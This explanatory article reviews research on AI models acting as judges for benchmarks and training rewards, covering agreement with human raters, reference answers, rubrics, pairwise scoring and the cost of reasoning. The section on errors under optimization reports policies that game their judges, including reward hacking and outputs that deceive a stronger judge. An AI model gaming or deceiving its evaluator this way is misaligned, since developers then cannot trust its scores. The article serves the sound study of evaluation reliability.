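# Reasoning models as judges of other AI systems: their use in training and benchmarking, and how far they can be trusted

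## What an AI judge is and why developers rely on one

An AI judge is an AI model that grades or compares the outputs of another AI model, a technique also called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use judges to score benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and to provide the feedback a model learns from during training. Some judges give a verdict straight away, while a reasoning judge first writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. Judges now do much of the work that paid human raters used to do, at a small fraction of the price. How far their scores can be trusted depends partly on the judge and partly on the use, since a judge accurate enough to compare two finished models can still be unsuitable for training one.

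### Models, policies and rewards

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on example answers to prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. To make a reasoning model, they train it further, by reinforcement learning or by imitation of another reasoning model, until it writes a long chain of thought before its answer, often checking and revising its steps.

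In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy responds to a prompt, the response receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with high rewards more likely. For verifiable tasks, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing code that must pass tests, a program can supply the reward. Writing an essay or giving advice is a non-verifiable task, because no program or answer key can settle how good the response is.

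The older way to get a reward for non-verifiable tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a question from a public dataset. Someone asked several models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. Developers collect many such preferences and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They fit the numbers so that differences between them predict people's choices:

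P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted split is even. If A leads by one point, people are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions. In the last stage, training adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the fine-tuned model it started as.

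Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same pipeline but replaces the raters with an AI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the term to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model compares responses using written principles.

### One prompt, three uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark MT-Bench. In one task, a model must write an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the post is engaging.

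To score a benchmark, a developer shows the finished post to a judge and asks for a mark out of ten, or shows it beside another model's post and asks which is better. If a question has a right answer, the developer can also give the judge a reference answer to compare against. MT-Bench has 80 questions of two turns each, so a model's score is the average of 160 marks. The developer records the score in a table, and the scoring doesn't change the model.

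The same prompt can also produce training data. The developer has the policy write two posts and uses the judge to choose between them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) worked out this method in detail at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave their judge instructions, the prompt and the two responses, then read off the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses can sway a judge, they ran it again with the order reversed and averaged the results. If the judge gave the first response a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the label would be 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. A reward model learns from thousands of these labels, and the policy learns from the reward model. The judge is no longer needed once reinforcement learning begins, so it is practical to use a large one.

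In the third use, the judge provides the reward during training. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 and took the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. A judge that put half its probability on 7 and half on 8 would give the blog post 7.5. They then rescaled the scores to a range from −1 to 1. This method avoids a weakness of the reward model, which learns from the responses of an early version of the policy and becomes outdated as the policy changes. It also means the policy trains directly against the judge, many thousands of times.

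### Cost, speed and missing answer keys

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is price. Lee and colleagues estimated from 2023 prices that one preference label cost $0.06 with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and $0.67 from a human annotation service. The AI figure covered two runs and a written chain of thought, while the human figure excluded the cost of training the annotators. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts a human label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at less than a cent. At those prices, a hundred thousand labels cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a judge, which has let many researchers run experiments they could not previously afford. Judges also return labels without the delay of recruiting and briefing raters, which matters to a developer who tests a model every few days.

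The other reason is that older automatic measures do not work on open-ended tasks. Some count the words a response shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of a blog post's quality. Multiple-choice exams miss what users care about. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, which had no fine-tuning, with Alpaca-13B, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two scored 47.0 and 48.1 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, but 2.61 and 4.53 out of ten on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using a judge's scores alone to show that judges are needed would be circular, but human raters in the same study produced win rates close to GPT-4's.

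### The early evidence of agreement with people

That study was the first systematic test of whether AI judges agree with people. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten MT-Bench questions in each of eight categories, from roleplay to maths, and collected answers from six models that ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. They recruited 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when its verdict changed with the order.

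With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time on the first turn, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. The claim that judges match people comes from these figures. With ties counted, they fell to 66% and 63%, where random verdicts would have given 33%. Excluding ties cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859, so the better-known 85% covers only cases where both had a clear favourite. Agreement also depended heavily on the models, ranging from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is at the low end of that range.

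Later work has made the result look more modest. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyzed the MT-Bench votes using Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement between people was 0.827, but the alpha was only 0.478. Between GPT-4 and people, raw agreement was 0.671 and the alpha was 0.396. Both alphas are far below 0.8, the usual threshold for reliable ratings. The treatment of ties may explain part of the gap between people and GPT-4, because the raw figure for people is close to Zheng and colleagues' number without ties, while the one for GPT-4 is close to their number with ties.

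A judge that agrees with people's preferences may still fail to identify the correct answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs of responses in which one was objectively better. A judge built on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, picked the better response about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

How closely a judge agrees with people depends on which people rated the items. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared a judge's scores with experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same news summaries. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Averaging such ratings into one label hides these differences. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which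 studied judges of code summaries and similar texts, found that pooled labels often make a judge appear to equal or surpass people on the items where people disagree.

The 2023 finding of parity with people holds up best for specific yes-or-no questions and worst for overall preference between two decent answers. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work in healthcare, uses GPT-5.4 to judge only whether an agent completed a given subtask. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 112 of 120 reviews, or 93.3%, the same rate at which the reviewers agreed with one another. The judge had passed half the sampled subtasks and failed the other half, so the high agreement could not have come from a sample dominated by one verdict.

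### The early evidence from training

Agreement on labels matters to a trainer only if the resulting policy is good. Lee and colleagues tested this by training policies on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. Human evaluators compared the summaries and helpful dialogue with the output of the fine-tuned starting model, and rated each harmless dialogue by itself. The figures in brackets correct for response length.

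| Human evaluators' rating | AI feedback | Human feedback | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) | – |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) | – |
| Dialogue rated harmless | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) | 64% (64%) |

AI feedback did as well as human feedback on the first two tasks and better on the third. However, both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length (figures in brackets) removes more than half of their lead over an even split. The correction reduces the measured benefit of both human and AI feedback, so the comparison between them still holds.

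The judge's labels matched human ones 78% of the time on summaries, against an earlier estimate of 73–77% for agreement between people. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the researchers had kept only the pairs on which the human raters were confident. Agreement was lower for smaller judges, falling to 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model. Yet when Lee and colleagues used that small model to give rewards during training, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same, and training still improved the model, with a win rate of 66%.

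Other researchers soon qualified the result. *HRLAIF* (2024) reported that plain AI labels agreed well with people on some categories of prompt but were notably weaker on others, mainly because the judge had trouble telling which response was more helpful. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argued that simply replacing human feedback with AI feedback in the same training method may be a poor choice on both performance and cost, although AI feedback remains promising if the labels are good and the responses varied enough. A later tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), notes findings that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

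Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" while AI labels are low-noise and high-bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but a biased judge makes the same mistake every time, and the model being trained learns it. This is one reason to expect developers to keep using human data. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but reports that companies across the industry still treat their human data as a major advantage. AI feedback has also spread to tasks that previously had no usable reward. Developers now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, and have a judge mark each response against them during reinforcement learning.

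### Why developers tried reasoning models as judges

One failure in the MT-Bench study suggested that reasoning might help AI judges. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. It failed in 6 trials when told to work out its own solution before grading, and in 3 when given a solution it had produced beforehand as a reference answer.

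Checking an answer of this kind takes several steps, which a judge cannot work through if it must give its verdict at once. A chain of thought lets the judge take those steps, and it lets a developer improve supervision by using more computation instead of training a larger judge. The gain may be small. When Lee and colleagues asked an ordinary model to explain itself before judging, its agreement with human labels on summaries rose from 76.1% to 77.5%. On harmlessness, asking for an explanation made no difference when the model had the more detailed instructions.

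Reasoning models had a larger effect, at least in mathematics. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges on 3,400 worked solutions averaging about seven and a half steps. For each solution, the judge had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The measure was the F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

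A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 75.5, while a non-reasoning model with 72 billion scored 61.2. Neither had been trained as a judge. Running the smaller model separately on each step of a solution raised its score to 78.6, about the same as the 78.3 scored by a 72-billion-parameter model trained specially for this job. Repeating each check several times and taking a majority vote raised the smaller model's score to 82.8. With the same total computation, picking the best of 8 candidate answers with a reasoning judge gave better results than picking the best of 64 with a judge that scored them directly.

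These problems have right answers and steps that can be checked in order, so the same gain may not appear when judging a travel blog. In *PRBench* (2025), AI judges marked responses to professional questions against criteria written by experts. The reasoning model o4-mini had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.603 with the experts, compared with 0.605 for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 and 0.589 between the experts themselves. A chain of thought may add little when the criteria already break the question into small parts.

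Researchers have continued to develop reasoning judges anyway. *JudgeLRM* (2025) argues that judging requires strong reasoning skills and uses reinforcement learning to train small judges in those skills. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) lists half a dozen projects that treat grading as a reasoning task, but warns that superficial features of a response can still fool judges that write out their reasoning.

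### Errors under optimization

Every judge makes some errors, and how much they matter depends on how the score is used. A score can be treated as the real quality of a response plus an error. On a benchmark, errors that affect all models equally don't change the ranking. Training, however, reinforces the responses with the highest scores, so between two responses of equal quality, the model being trained will come to favour the one with the more favourable error.

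A judge that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred is excellent on a fixed test set. But if the bad answers it accepts share a feature that is easy to produce, a policy that happens to produce it gets a high reward and learns to do so more often. The judge may eventually accept the policy's bad answers nearly every time, even though the judge itself has not changed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits it but doesn't rule it out. Lee and colleagues may have seen a harmless case. Their policies, whether trained with human or AI feedback, often added stray symbols to the ends of summaries, and the researchers removed these symbols before people rated the summaries.

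Their appendix compares two reward models trained on AI labels that differed only in the instructions given to the judge. The first matched held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time and the second 74.2%, but people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second, 59% to 41%. Though this is a single comparison, it is a reason to be wary of choosing a training judge by its accuracy on a fixed test. Reasoning judges have problems in training too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against them learned to get high marks from a stronger judge by producing outputs that deceived it.

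## Deciding what the judge sees and what it returns

Before choosing a model to act as judge, a developer has to decide what the judge will see and what kind of verdict it will return. Besides the prompt and the answer, the judge may see a reference answer or the reasoning behind the answer. It may return yes-or-no marks, a single score, or a preference between two answers. A judge has fewer chances to make a mistake when it has less to work out for itself, and some tasks don't need a judge.

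### Checking by program

A program that can check the answer takes almost no compute to run, gives the same result every time, and is unaffected by fluent writing. But a program that looks for "John F. Kennedy" rejects "JFK", and a policy trained on its results gets no reward for a correct answer that is worded differently.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less models gain from training when exact matching, rather than a judge, decides the reward. They trained three models to recall facts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B started at 30.2% correct. It reached 32.1% with exact matching and 46.4% when a judge compared each answer with the reference answer. The other two models gained 1.4 and 3.7 points with exact matching, against 14.1 and 12.7 with the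 judge. The same judge also marked the final test, so the size of these gains depends on how well it marks.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

If the question is who won a particular race, a judge with a reference answer only has to check whether two short phrases name the same driver, rather than identify the winner itself.

To see how well their judge did this, Yang, Zang and colleagues had people label 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, matched their labels on 89 of the earlier answers and 95 of the later ones. Every disagreement was a correct answer that the judge had rejected, so its false-positive rate was zero at both stages. Five other judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted no wrong answers from the same sample.

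The researchers conclude that the policy had not learned to exploit the judge, since exploitation would have lowered agreement after training. The sample is too small to support quite that much. Only a wrong answer can produce a false positive, and people found just 44 wrong answers before training and 36 after it. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives among n wrong answers is

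(1 − p)^n

With 36 wrong answers, the chance that the judge accepts none of them stays above 5% until p, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, reaches about 8%. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in fifty would accept none in a sample this size about half the time. So the check rules out a policy that routinely fools the judge, but not one that fools it occasionally. The rise from 89 to 95 could easily be chance.

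*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, includes a larger check of a different judge, which had a reference answer for each answer it judged. People labelled 300 answers, and the judge's verdicts matched their labels on 92.67% of them. The judge accepted 197 answers, 7 of which were wrong. These totals imply that about 95 of the 300 answers were wrong, which gives a false-positive rate of about 7%.

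A judge can also disregard its reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to mark by the reference provided. Half the answers matched it, so guessing would score 50%. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-30B was right 98.5% of the time with the original references and 69.7% with randomly swapped ones. On science questions, its accuracy with swapped references fell to 49.3%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the swapped reference. Accuracy hardly changed when the swapped reference matched the judge's own wrong answer, which suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but favoured their own answers over the reference.

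The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost only 7.2 points on the factual questions, and GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset. Asking ordinary judges to think step by step did not solve the problem. Many facts change after a judge's training ends, so a reference can contradict what the judge learned even though few developers use wrong references on purpose. If the reference is wrong, a judge that overrides it may be right, but the developer then can't tell whether the score reflects the reference or the judge's own knowledge.

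A good example can guide the judge even when a task, such as writing an essay, has no single right answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had GPT-4o write a response to each prompt and showed it to 11 weaker judges as they chose between two other responses. Average agreement with human labels across five datasets rose from 73.7% to 79.1%. Earlier prompts that supplied the same kind of reference, but gave little guidance on how to use it, reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The weakest judges tended to gain most. Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's stayed at about 86%.

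Shi and colleagues paid only about $40 for 60,000 references of this kind from DeepSeek-V3, then had two models judge their own answers during training. Both models scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher on two benchmarks when they had judged with the references than when they had judged without them. AI judges also score those benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from copying a style that AI judges favour.

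### Judging without a reference

A judge with no reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge. It can answer the question first and use that answer as the reference, which helped GPT-4 with the maths questions in MT-Bench. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made judges much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right. When their own answer was wrong, they did worse, because they marked down correct answers that differed from it. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, self-written references raised average accuracy by only one point, from 72.3% to 73.3%. The method suits questions the judge can usually answer, where it needs the least help.

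### Showing the judge the answering model's reasoning

If the answer comes from a reasoning model, the developer can show the judge that model's chain of thought as well. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether this helps. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets and asked ten judges whether a model's answers were correct, once with the answer alone and once with the reasoning too. The judges had no reference answer. On Natural Questions, where 23.2% of the answers were correct, the reasoning had these effects:

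| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 33% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 74% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63% → 76% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 84% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

When shown the reasoning, the small judge accepted most of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more errors but also rejected nearly half of the correct answers, which lowered its overall accuracy only slightly because correct answers were rare. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy instead rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it accepted 99% of the answers, and a judge that accepted all of them would have scored 94%, because 94% were correct.

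Even the strong judges had trouble when a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning. All of them accepted more answers after seeing its chains of thought, apparently because its wrong answers came with plausible arguments. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of each chain. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. Inserting such statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. The judges evidently responded to how smoothly the reasoning read as well as to what it established.

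These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A reasoning judge could check the model's reasoning step by step and might do better, but until someone shows that it does, hiding that reasoning from the judge is the safer default when only the final answer matters. A model can reach a correct answer by flawed steps, and a judge that sees those steps may reject the answer. If the developer wants to grade the reasoning itself, the judge has to see it.

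### Marking against a rubric

When quality has several parts, a rubric lets the developer name them and say how much each is worth. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a form in which desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The judge gives each criterion a mark g, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

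R = [Σ w · g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w| (over all weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives a weight of 5 to listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 to asking about current medicines, and −2 to recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that lists the symptoms but doesn't ask about medicines or recommend an unsafe dose scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it also recommended an unsafe dose, it would score 0.5. An empty answer would score 0.2 because it recommends no unsafe dose, so the score is not a percentage of quality.

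A developer can see from the marks why an answer scored badly, which an overall score doesn't show. Rubrics can also make a weak judge more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained, non-reasoning Qwen3-14B with a stronger judge from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect. However, the stronger judge had written the rubrics, so the weaker judge was partly using the stronger one's criteria. Once the weaker judge had been trained on the stronger one's scores, rubrics raised agreement by less than two points.

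*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from training. The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, to train a policy to write research reports. After one pass through the data, the policy scored 42.8 on a research benchmark when the reward came from separate rubric scores and 38.6 when it came from one overall score. With a variant of GRPO, the difference was only about a point. Marking criteria one at a time also multiplies the number of judge calls by the number of criteria, and a policy can learn to satisfy the listed criteria while neglecting everything else.

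### Giving one overall score

An overall score needs no rubric and only one call per answer. Its main weakness is coarseness. If a judge gives all eight answers in a group a 7, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can get a finer signal from the expected score, the weighted average that the Google researchers used as a reward:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is each possible mark and p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge puts 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8, the score is 7.4. If it puts the 0.4 on 6 instead, the score is 6.6. The most likely mark is 7 in both cases, so the ordinary method would record a tie.

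*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the expected score was more accurate than the likeliest mark in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one dataset of paired answers, GPT-4o's likeliest marks tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those. This advantage shrinks when the judge reasons first, because by the end of a written explanation the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one mark. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. These were brief explanations by ordinary models, but the expected score will also add little for a reasoning judge that ends its chain of thought with nearly all its probability on a 7. Running the judge several times and averaging the marks would restore some of the detail, but would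 take several times the compute.

Scores also have to be consistent from one answer to the next, but a judge that sees answers one at a time may draw the line between pass and fail in different places. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) addresses this by training the judge on contrasting pairs, in which one answer meets a criterion and the other doesn't. After training, the judge still marks answers one at a time, and its F1 score, averaged over criteria, rose by 2.5 points to 90.4.

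### Comparing answers with one another

Pairwise judging avoids the need for a stable scale, because the judge only has to say which of two answers is better. To turn these preferences into rewards, a developer can compare every answer in a group with every other and use its win rate:

r(answer) = number of other answers it beats / (K − 1)

K is the number of answers in the group. When K is 8, an answer that beats five of its seven rivals gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The average win rate in a group is always one half, however good or bad the answers are, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. The developer needs a fixed opponent to measure improvement, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used GPT-4o's answers.

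Comparing every pair in a group of K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows roughly with the square of K. Four answers need 6 comparisons, eight need 28 and sixteen need 120. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles these figures. With groups of five, Shi and colleagues needed 10 comparisons for each of 60,000 prompts, or 600,000 judgements. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware.

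A knockout tournament is cheaper, since eight answers need only seven comparisons to produce a winner. Yang, Chen and colleagues repeated such tournaments with the answers reshuffled and added up each answer's wins. They compared the results after one pass through the training data:

| Source of the reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
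| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

The table's evidence that comparison works better than scoring is weaker than it looks. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the drop from three tournaments to four suggests a lot of noise. The model that judged during training also scored the benchmark. After a second pass, the best pointwise method reached 50.7 and the all-pairs method 50.6, though the best tournament reached 55.1.

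Comparison has its own problems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) took the weaker answers and added irrelevant features that judges tend to like. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the verdicts from absolute scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small judges kept picking winners between answers they scored nearly equally, and often picked a different winner when asked the same question again. Stronger judges may handle pairs better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of one dataset when it compared answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately, while the smaller models often did better with separate scores.

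For grading against a reference or a rubric, where the developer needs to know whether an answer is good enough, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) recommends pointwise scores. The winner of a pairwise comparison may still be a bad answer. Pairwise comparisons make more sense for collecting preferences or choosing between two finished models, because the developer runs them only once. Reinforcement learning requires new comparisons for every batch, so a developer should try a rubric or an expected score first.

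## Choosing or training a reasoning judge

After deciding what the judge will see and return, a developer chooses which model will judge and whether it should reason first. Many recent models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so the developer can test both modes of the same model before choosing. A developer who needs very large numbers of verdicts can also train a small judge.

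### When reasoning is worth its cost

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what reasoning contributes by running the same Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning on and off. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model would also reflect differences in size and training. The judges chose between the two answers in labelled pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. RewardBench covers chat, safety, maths and code, and RewardBench 2 adds factual accuracy and precise instruction-following.

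| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Tokens used with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times as many |

Even with reasoning off, the prompt called for a short explanation before the verdict. The table therefore shows the gain from a long chain of thought over a short explanation, and the gain over a judge that gives only a verdict may be larger.

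The gains from reasoning were concentrated in maths and code. On safety and knowledge questions they were small, and reasoning sometimes made the verdicts worse. Zhang and colleagues give an example of each outcome. One maths problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because 49 contributes two factors of 7. Without reasoning, the judge preferred a more detailed solution that miscounted 49, but with reasoning it did the calculation and chose the other solution. A question about why Mars looks red needed no calculation, because one answer gave iron oxide as the cause and the other copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly with or without reasoning. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge was right without reasoning, but with reasoning it focused on side issues and chose the wrong answer.

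Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found broader benefits. They also switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models, but used only RewardBench and showed every pair in both orders. They then tried other ways to help the non-reasoning judge. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in per cent and compute relative to the plain non-reasoning judge:

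| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised the judge's average score by 10.5 points. The judge improved almost as much on hard chat, where the differences between answers are subtle, as on maths and code. In a multilingual version of the benchmark, the average rose from 75.6 to 84.5.

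The two studies' results on safety are more similar than their titles suggest. Reasoning added 3.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter judge and nothing for the 1.7-billion one, while a rubric helped both much more. Whether a model should have refused a request depends on a policy, which the rubric states and a judge can't work out by reasoning for longer. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained about 19 points from reasoning on ordinary chat and on maths and code, but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without reasoning.

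The two estimates of how much more computation reasoning takes, six times and less than twice, differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens the judge generated, while Jayarao and colleagues counted all the computation, including reading the prompt and the answers. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 tokens, then writes 100 without reasoning or 600 with it. Reasoning makes it write six times as much, but the total it processes rises only from 1,100 tokens to 1,600, or about 1.5 times. The first measure is more relevant to a developer who pays by the generated token or has to wait for each verdict, and the second to someone running a judge on their own hardware to grade long answers.

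Evidence from harder problems also favours reasoning, though it comes from comparisons between different models. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) had judges mark 3,740 answers to competition-level maths problems without a reference answer. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Non-reasoning judges scored 55% to 69%, and existing reasoning judges 74% to 79%. On programming tasks, *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that a reasoning model as small as Qwen3-8B can beat non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, all 26 judges it tested could change their verdicts when the researchers reordered the answers or renamed variables.

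Using a bigger judge doesn't always solve the problem either. *AgentJudgeBench* tested judges of AI agents that use software tools. On hard cases without a known correct result, all the judges levelled off at 77–82% accuracy, whatever their size. Structured rubrics improved agreement with the labels by up to 6.5 points.

### Reasoning only on some cases

If reasoning helps on some pairs and not on others, a developer can save money by using it selectively. The simplest way would be to have the judge classify each pair as needing reasoning or not. Zhang and colleagues tried this, but the judges classified more than 99% of pairs as needing reasoning, so it saved almost no money.

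They instead trained a router, a small separate network that decides which mode to use. They first ran a judge in both modes on 40,000 labelled pairs, recording whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router receives a numerical summary of the prompt and the two answers, and returns the probability that the judge should reason. Training adjusts the router to get as many right verdicts as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget. It does this by putting a price on tokens, λ, which rises when the router overspends and falls when it has money left. Leaving aside a term that keeps the router's choices from becoming too rigid, reasoning is worthwhile when

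p(right with reasoning) − p(right without) > λ × (cost with reasoning − cost without)

Suppose a verdict takes 6 units of compute with reasoning and 1 without, and λ is 0.02. To justify the 5 extra units, reasoning has to raise the chance of a right verdict by more than 10 percentage points. The judge would then use reasoning for a maths pair if it raised that chance from 60% to 85%, but not for a chat pair if it raised it only from 94% to 95%.

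In one test, a router chose between Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model built from it for each pair. The non-reasoning judge was right on 67.3% of pairs, and reasoning on every pair raised this to 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. The router reached 79.4% at about twice the cost of not reasoning, and 80.9% at 2.9 times. Choosing pairs for reasoning at random cost slightly more than that and gave 76.1%. A router can be more accurate than constant reasoning because it avoids reasoning on some of the pairs where reasoning makes the judgment worse.

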